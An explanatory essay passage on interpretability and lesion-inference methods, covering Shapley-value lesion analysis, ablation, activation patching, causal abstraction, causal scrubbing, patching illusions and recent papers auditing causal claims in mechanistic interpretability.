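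Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, later tested the methods on simulated deficits, so they knew which areas were responsible. They used the lesions of the 581 patients Mah and colleagues had studied and divided the brain into 41 areas. In some simulations a deficit appeared only if two chosen areas were both damaged, as with the hands and the cup. In others, damage to either area was enough, as with the hands and the jar. The Shapley method and another multivariate method identified the right areas considerably more accurately than methods that examine each area separately.

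This is encouraging, but the test was easier than real research. Most of the invented deficits depended on only one or two areas. The researchers also trained the programs in two or three ways and kept the most accurate results. If they judged accuracy by agreement with the known answer, nobody could make the same choice with real patients, because the answer isn't known.

Researchers have since applied the method to much finer divisions of the brain. In *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) studied weakness of the left arm and leg in 272 patients. They divided the brain into 150 regions and fibre tracts, plus one category for the rest, which gives about 3 × 10⁴⁵ combinations. They sampled 1,000 orderings of these parts, used a program to predict the scores, and repeatedly discarded the least important regions. The strongest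 contributions came from the internal capsule, the corticospinal tract and a tract leading towards the cerebellum, all in the right hemisphere.

These are plausible answers, since the corticospinal tract is the main route for voluntary movement and the right hemisphere controls the left side of the body. Toba and colleagues report that the program's predictions behind these answers were correct for 95 per cent of patients, against 80 per cent by chance. That is less impressive than it looks, because only 30 of the 272 patients had the weakness, so a program that always predicted "no weakness" would have been correct for about 89 per cent.

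### What a complete table leaves out

Even if a researcher tested every combination without error, the results would show only how much each part contributes to a score. The garage door needs both its motor and its power supply to open, so their table is the same as the jar's. Each part has a Shapley value of ½, and their interaction is +1. Swapping the labels "motor" and "power supply" would not change the table, even though the motor lifts the door and the power supply provides current.

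The values also depend on what the score measures. Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which researchers had destroyed pairs of sensory neurons in a tiny worm and counted how often it reached the source of an attractive chemical. One pair, called ASH, had a negative value, so worms would on average score higher without it. Other experiments have shown that ASH helps worms avoid toxic chemicals, which this test did not measure. A worm without the pair might not live long outside the laboratory.

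A table of combinations can still suggest what the parts do, if researchers already know something about them. The same paper examined five genes that help yeast survive ultraviolet light by copying DNA past the damage. Experimenters had tested 21 of the 32 combinations of missing genes, and a program predicted the others. An approximate formula for survival, compared with normal yeast, was

survival = RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1)

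where each gene counts as 1 if present and 0 if missing. (The fifth gene contributed too little to appear.) RAD18 multiplies everything, so in this approximation nothing else helps without it. RAD24 and ELG1, however, still help when REV3 is missing, which no experiment that removed one gene at a time could have shown.

REV3 encodes an enzyme that copies DNA, and RAD24 and ELG1 are thought to help attach such enzymes to the DNA strand. If RAD24 and ELG1 are useful without REV3, they are probably attaching a different copying enzyme, and Kaufman and colleagues named a likely candidate. Someone who had only the formula could learn which genes work together, but not that any of them encodes an enzyme that copies DNA.

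## What further evidence is needed to say what a part does?

Removing a part is not enough to find out what it does. Researchers can also restore its signal after damage, give it a signal that belongs to a different input, or disconnect it and substitute something that does the job they think the part does.

### From dependence to a stated operation

The three-digit adder is simple enough to show what evidence different claims about a part require. Its first carry wire passes a 1 from the ones column to the twos column when both numbers are odd. The table lists four claims a researcher might make about this wire, from weakest to strongest.

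| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some answers depend on the wire | Cut it | 6 of the 36 sums go wrong |
| Only certain sums depend on it | Cut it and try many kinds of sum | Only sums of two odd numbers go wrong |
| Its signal can change an answer | Copy its value from 1 + 1 into 2 + 0 | The answer changes from 2 to 4 |
| It sends a 1 when both numbers are odd, which adds 2 to the answer | Predict the result of many such swaps, then drive the wire with a device that only checks whether both numbers are odd | The predictions hold wherever the answer fits in three digits, and all 36 sums come out right |

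Copying the wire's value during 3 + 3 into 2 + 0 also changes the answer from 2 to 4, as the fourth claim predicts. The idea that the wire is a special part for adding 1 and 1 could explain the third result, but it gives no reason to expect the wire's value during 3 + 3 to affect 2 + 0.

Results from language models are rarely this clean, so researchers use scores. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, define three of them for a set of parts *S*:

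- necessity = 1 − (performance with *S* ablated / normal performance)
- sufficiency = performance with everything except *S* ablated / normal performance
- specificity = size of the effect on the target behaviour / total size of the effects on the target and a list of control behaviours

They recommend comparing the first two scores with those of random sets of the same size. The scores still need careful interpretation. In Gong and colleagues' figures for GPT-2 small, the three main name-mover heads have a necessity of only 0.11, because other heads compensate. Adding the eight backup heads to the set raises it to 0.51. Specificity depends on how many controls the researcher thinks of. If ablating a head lowers the target score by 0.4 and one control score by 0.1, its specificity is 0.8. Including eight more controls that each fall by 0.1 lowers the same head's specificity to 0.31.

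Usually only a set of parts is sufficient for a behaviour. A garage door motor, for example, can't open the door if every other part of the opener is disabled. A circuit may be sufficient and still contain parts that contribute nothing to the behaviour. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports formal tests of several published circuits. In two of them, removing 20 per cent of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit imitated the full model.

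### Putting a signal back

Researchers can also test sufficiency by patching a part's activity from a second input into a run on the first. The usual score is how far this moves the output towards the second input's output:

recovery = (patched score − first score) / (second score − first score)

Suppose a model's score for "are" over "is" is −2 for a singular subject and +2 for a plural one. If patching a head from the plural prompt into the singular one raises the score from −2 to 1, the recovery is 3/4, because the patch closes 3 of the 4 points between the two original scores. Barez and colleagues warn that recovery can go above 1 or below 0, and that it is unreliable when the two original scores are close. If those scores were −0.1 and 0.1, a patch that raised the score by 1 would have a recovery of 5.

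A high recovery shows that the part's signal can change the answer, given the state of everything else, but not that the model needs that signal to produce the answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object that researchers often report such a result as finding "the mechanism" for a behaviour, when another set of parts might have done equally well. They endorse an earlier recommendation to test in both directions, by putting the right signal into a failing run and the wrong signal into a successful one.

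### Why an ablation tests only a coarse hypothesis

Patching is much more informative when the researcher predicts the new answer. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a part of it called *H* may hold the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but gives *H* the value it had when the network ran on 4, 7 and 9. If *H* does hold the sum of the first two numbers, the network should now answer 14, which is 4 + 7 + 3, instead of 6.

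| What *H* holds | Predicted answer after the swap | Predicted result of ablating *H* |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 4 + 7 + 3 = 14 | errors |
| The first number | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | errors |
| The second number | 1 + 7 + 3 = 11 | errors |
| The final total | 4 + 7 + 9 = 20 | errors |
| Nothing relevant | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | no errors |

An ablation can only distinguish the last row from the first four, while the swap distinguishes all five rows from one another.

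*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a general theory. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm with named variables and matches each variable to a part of the network. The researcher then performs interchange interventions, making the same swap in the algorithm and the network and comparing their outputs. If the outputs agree for every swap, the algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network. If they agree for most swaps, the proportion that agree measures how well the algorithm approximates the network.

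Geiger and colleagues describe ablation using an algorithm whose only variables are the input, the output and a switch. When the switch is off, the output is whatever the network normally produces. When it is on, the output is the degraded behaviour that the researcher expects from the lesion, such as bad captions for pictures of dogs, with other behaviour unchanged. The lesion passes the test if the damaged network's behaviour matches the algorithm's output. But nothing in this algorithm represents the concept of a dog or the values it might take. They write that ablation studies "do not characterize how that concept is used".

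A more detailed algorithm is only useful if someone can think of it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers must choose which matches between variables and parts to test, and may miss the real structure if they choose the wrong ones. One remedy is distributed alignment search, in which a program looks for the directions in a layer's activity that best behave like a chosen variable. This helps when a network spreads a variable over many neurons. But because the program looks for directions that pass the test, a high score may reflect a match that the search created and not one that the network uses, as Lin and Liu (2026) warn in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. Testing the directions on new inputs would catch some of these cases, but not a direction that reliably changes the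 answer by a route the network doesn't normally use.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan and colleagues, 2022) tests a hypothesis by replacing parts' activity in ways that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true. If a part carries only one piece of information, replacing its activity with its activity on another input that shares that information shouldn't hurt the model's performance. If a part is irrelevant, its activity on any input should work as a replacement. The method makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run.

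Redwood Research's example is a network that takes three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines their results, and part C and the third number are irrelevant. Suppose the input is 5, 6 and 7. Under this hypothesis, researchers can replace part A's activity with its activity on the input 8, 0 and 4, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. They can't use that input for part B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. They can use any input for part C, because it is supposed to be irrelevant.

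The full procedure works backwards from the output:

1. Choose an input at random.
2. For each part that feeds the output and that the hypothesis calls important, choose another input at random on which the part should carry the same information.
3. For the parts that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, choose any input at random.
4. Repeat the process for whatever feeds the important parts, until it reaches the network's inputs.
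5. Run the network with all these substitutions, and average its loss over many repetitions.

If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay the same. On Redwood Research's scale, 100 per cent is the normal loss and 0 per cent is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled.

One test of the method used a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing ones, and that a third head checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. More detailed versions specified where each check gets its information. The hypothesis scored 88 per cent with the details for the first two heads, 84 with those for the third head instead, and 72 with both. Even at 88 per cent, the loss was far above the model's normal loss of 0.0003.

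Part of this trial tested a proposed operation by replacement. Redwood Research claimed that an early head computes the proportion of brackets that are opening ones. They wrote a formula to estimate the head's output from this proportion. They then kept the estimate and replaced the remainder (the actual output minus the estimate) with the remainder from another input. This kind of test comes closest to driving the carry wire with a separate device. It can show that the proposed operation is enough for the task without showing that the head follows the same steps as the formula.

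How good a replacement looks also depends on the ablation it is compared with. Barez and colleagues describe a common score for replacements, the share of the damage from ablating the part that the replacement prevents. Suppose that a model's loss is normally 3.0 and rises to 3.3 with the replacement. If zeroing the part raises the loss to 13, the replacement prevents 97 per cent of the damage. If mean ablation raises it to 4, the same replacement prevents only 70 per cent. A researcher can therefore report a higher score for the same replacement by choosing a more destructive ablation.

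### What a scrubbing score leaves open

Redwood Research's second trial concerned induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated phrase. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared, they help the model predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". The usual account is that an earlier head marks each word with the word before it, and the induction head then finds a word marked "Harry". In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35 per cent of the performance. A revised account recovered 86 per cent. It let the head compare three consecutive words, gave it more information about the current word, and treated three earlier heads separately.

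The result is good evidence that the simple account left out a lot. An ablation could not have shown this, because removing induction heads damages the model whichever account is right. But the improved score is harder to interpret. One of the researchers wrote a few months later that he had thought he knew how to read the numbers but was "actually pretty confused". A score of 86 per cent could mean that the hypothesis is nearly complete, or that it is wrong about something that matters only occasionally.

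A hypothesis can also score well by ruling out very little. The hypothesis that every part carries complete information about the input allows no real exchanges, so the network runs normally and scores 100 per cent. If a part only signals whether a sum is greater than 10, the hypothesis that it holds the exact sum will also pass, because two inputs with the same sum are always on the same side of 10. An interchange intervention could refute that hypothesis. If the part held the exact sum, replacing its value for a sum of 12 with its value for a sum of 14 should change the answer, but here the answer would stay the same.

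Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing in general uses the researcher's algorithm to choose which inputs count as equivalent but never intervenes on the algorithm itself. They conclude that the switch they used to describe an ordinary circuit ablation can also describe a scrubbing test. Scrubbing's exchanges test more than a single ablation does, because a wrong account of what a part carries will usually allow a harmful exchange. But they all test for an absence of change, whereas an interchange intervention can also test for a particular change.

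Redwood Research described several other ways in which a false hypothesis could pass. Scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. A hypothesis can also score better by leaving out parts that oppose the correct answer, such as GPT-2's negative name-movers. Suppose that one group of heads normally adds 3 to the margin and another subtracts 1, leaving 2. If a hypothesis includes only the first group and is partly wrong about it, scrubbing might reduce that group's contribution to 2. Scrubbing also gives the omitted second group activity from random inputs, so its contribution might average zero. The margin is still 2, so the hypothesis seems perfect.

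Redwood Research suggested letting an opponent add the details that change the score most to the hypothesis. In this example, the opponent would add the second group, and the margin would fall to 1. This should work well if the opponent can think of the missing part.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the method had produced mainly negative results and helped persuade his team to stop working on interpretability. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. Another commenter replied that the method had worked reasonably well on tiny models, and that published accounts of how small networks do modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) had passed when tested with it. They can both be right, and a test that most explanations fail is still useful, although researchers have little incentive to run it on their own.

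### A patch can open an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) showed another way a successful patch can mislead researchers. Researchers often patch only one direction in a layer's activity, and the patch may then work through a pathway that is normally dormant.

A layer with two numbers is enough to produce the effect. The first number is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, but no later layer uses it. The second would push the model towards "are" if it were positive and "is" if it were negative, but it is always 0 in normal use. The model gets its answers from somewhere else entirely. A researcher now patches the diagonal direction, which combines the two numbers equally, from a plural prompt into a singular one:

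| State | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Plural prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Singular prompt | −1 | 0 |
| Singular prompt after the diagonal patch | 0 | 1 |

The second number is now 1, so the model's output shifts towards "are". The researcher might conclude that the diagonal direction carries the subject's grammatical number, although the intact model uses neither component for this purpose. Patching each number separately would reveal the mistake. Patching the first has no effect because later layers don't use it, and patching the second has no effect because it replaces 0 with 0.

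Ablating the same direction would not expose the illusion. Deleting the diagonal from the plural state leaves ½ and −½, which pushes the model towards "is" and may cause errors. Khemais notes that illusions of this kind can pass the usual checks for both sufficiency and necessity.

In a reply, Wu and colleagues disputed the word "illusion". They argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition also covers explanations that everyone would want to accept, and that the cases found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The objection has some merit, because a real network may spread one variable over directions that each do little alone. In the two-number example, however, the patch certainly creates a state that never otherwise occurs. A researcher who has found a promising direction can at least check whether the patched activity resembles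 activity in normal runs, and whether the effect persists when the direction is split into the component that later layers use and the component that they ignore.

Lin and Liu audited published papers and found that those on activation patching were less likely than those on other methods to treat a good score as proof of a causal claim. They attribute this difference to the warning from the work on illusions.

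### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers can also test a claim about where something is stored by trying to change it there. Meng and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to look for where a model stores facts. They added noise to the model's representation of the subject, so that it could no longer correctly complete a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and then restored the activity at one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. They supported their conclusion by editing the model at the place they had found, after which it answered as if a different fact were true.

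Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing across layers. They found that the strength of a layer's tracing effect did not predict how well an edit there would work. Edits could succeed in layers that tracing had not picked out.

This removes much of the support that successful editing seemed to give to tracing, but it doesn't show that tracing found the wrong place. Tracing shows where restoring information brings back an answer, while editing shows where a change to the weights can override one. On the adder, a researcher could turn every answer of 4 into 5 by adding a small device to the output. The device would work, but its position would have nothing to do with where the adder handles carries.

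Joshi and colleagues describe the same gap in other methods. A probe may detect a concept in a model's activity with high accuracy, yet adding or subtracting the probe's direction may not reliably change the model's behaviour. The model may contain information in one place and use it in another, and the best place for a researcher to intervene may be a third.

### Networks with known workings

Disputes like these would be easier to settle if researchers knew the right answer. Jonas and Kording already knew how their chip worked, and two projects now offer something similar for transformers. Tracr compiles a short program written by a person into the weights of a transformer, so its user knows which part carries out each step. InterpBench contains transformers trained to behave as a given algorithm would under interchange interventions. They are meant to resemble ordinary trained models more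 closely than compiled ones do.

With such a network, researchers can score the method instead of the model by counting how many of the real parts the method finds and how many irrelevant parts it adds. A high sufficiency score does not reveal either count. They should also check the method's description of what each part does, because a method could list every component of the adder correctly and still describe the carry wires as "1 + 1" and "2 + 2" parts.

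Success in these trials would be weaker evidence than failure, because a compiled network may have none of the backup parts that make ablation misleading in GPT-2 small. A method can do well there just because the problem doesn't arise. Benchmarks based on ordinary models avoid this weakness but have no complete answer key. RAVEL, for example, tests whether a method can isolate a concept well enough for a swap to have the predicted effect. Barez and colleagues describe this as a test of causal claims, but it can't show whether the method has missed another route to the same behaviour.

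Even in a small network, researchers need to test a rule on cases they did not use to find it. Khemais had a formula that predicted the effects of removing parts but ignored interactions between them. Among 14 combinations of ablations in small transformers trained on an artificial task, a measure of those interactions cleanly separated the cases where the formula worked from those where it failed. The separation disappeared in 25 further combinations from the same networks, although stronger interactions still tended to go with worse predictions, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over all 39.

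### Matching the claim to the evidence

Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers should say more exactly what they are claiming. Joshi and colleagues, writing in February, use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that sorts causal questions into three levels. They apply it to a model's refusal of harmful requests:

| Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|
| Does some internal activity go along with refusal? | Someone can predict refusal from that activity |
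| Does changing the activity change how often the model refuses? | Changing it there affects refusal in the conditions tested |
| On this harmful request, which the model answered, what change would have made it refuse? | The change would have caused a refusal in this case |

None of these results shows that the activity is the only source of refusal, or that the same change will work against a new way of tricking the model. If a developer suppressed the activity and refusals stopped, that would therefore be good evidence that refusal depends on it under the tests used. Showing that the activity specifically represents the harmfulness of a request would take other evidence, for instance that swapping it between a harmful and a harmless request makes the model respond to each as if it were the other, without changing unrelated answers.

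Joshi and colleagues regard claims at the third level as largely impossible to verify without special supervision. This seems too pessimistic about simple changes to a network's activity. Researchers can run the network again on the same request with one value altered and its random choices fixed, so they can often observe what would have happened. The doubt is more convincing when the question involves a human concept, such as what the model would have done if it had thought the request was harmless, because researchers may not know which change in activity corresponds to that.

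They also ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers, comparing the level of each claim's wording with the level of its evidence. The wording was stronger than the evidence in 53.5 per cent of the claims they could score, and the rate was higher in papers that set out to discover circuits. The overall figure fell to 47 per cent when they stopped counting some conventional phrases, such as "the circuit".

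These figures are a rough guide to how easily a reader could be misled. Language models did the scoring and agreed only moderately about the level of the wording. A hedged claim such as "may encode" counted the same as "encodes", and the researchers say the study does not measure what authors meant or whether their results are correct. The levels are also debatable, because the scheme puts causal scrubbing at the top, whereas Geiger and colleagues describe it with the same on/off switch as an ablation.

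Lin and Liu, in the May paper, are more concerned with unstated assumptions. A patching experiment supports a claim about a particular pathway only if the patch doesn't also open a dormant one, for example, and a high recovery score doesn't test this. They ask anyone who makes a causal claim to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to support it.
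3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions depend on it, or say what result would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if an important assumption failed.

Lin and Liu read ten well-known papers and found no separate section on such assumptions in any of them, although six discussed some assumptions. Five papers treated a good score as causal support without stating the assumptions behind it, and three did so in part. The other two kept the issues separate, and both were critiques of existing methods. A larger audit of 30 papers, with two human coders, also found no separate section, and between 19 and 26 of the papers used a score in place of the assumptions.

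The larger audit adds less than it appears to, because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and could hardly have found a section in the main text. The ten-paper audit did cover main texts, but one person coded it and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, as they acknowledge. The field has also never required a section with a particular heading, so the lack of one is weak evidence of carelessness.

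They are a little unfair to their main example, Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect object circuit, when they say that Wang and colleagues never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways. Wang and colleagues found the backup name-movers, which are parallel pathways, and as Redwood Research notes, they checked that their circuit included all the parts with similar roles. But they did not say plainly that their conclusions depended on having found them all. Saying so would have helped later researchers know what to look for.
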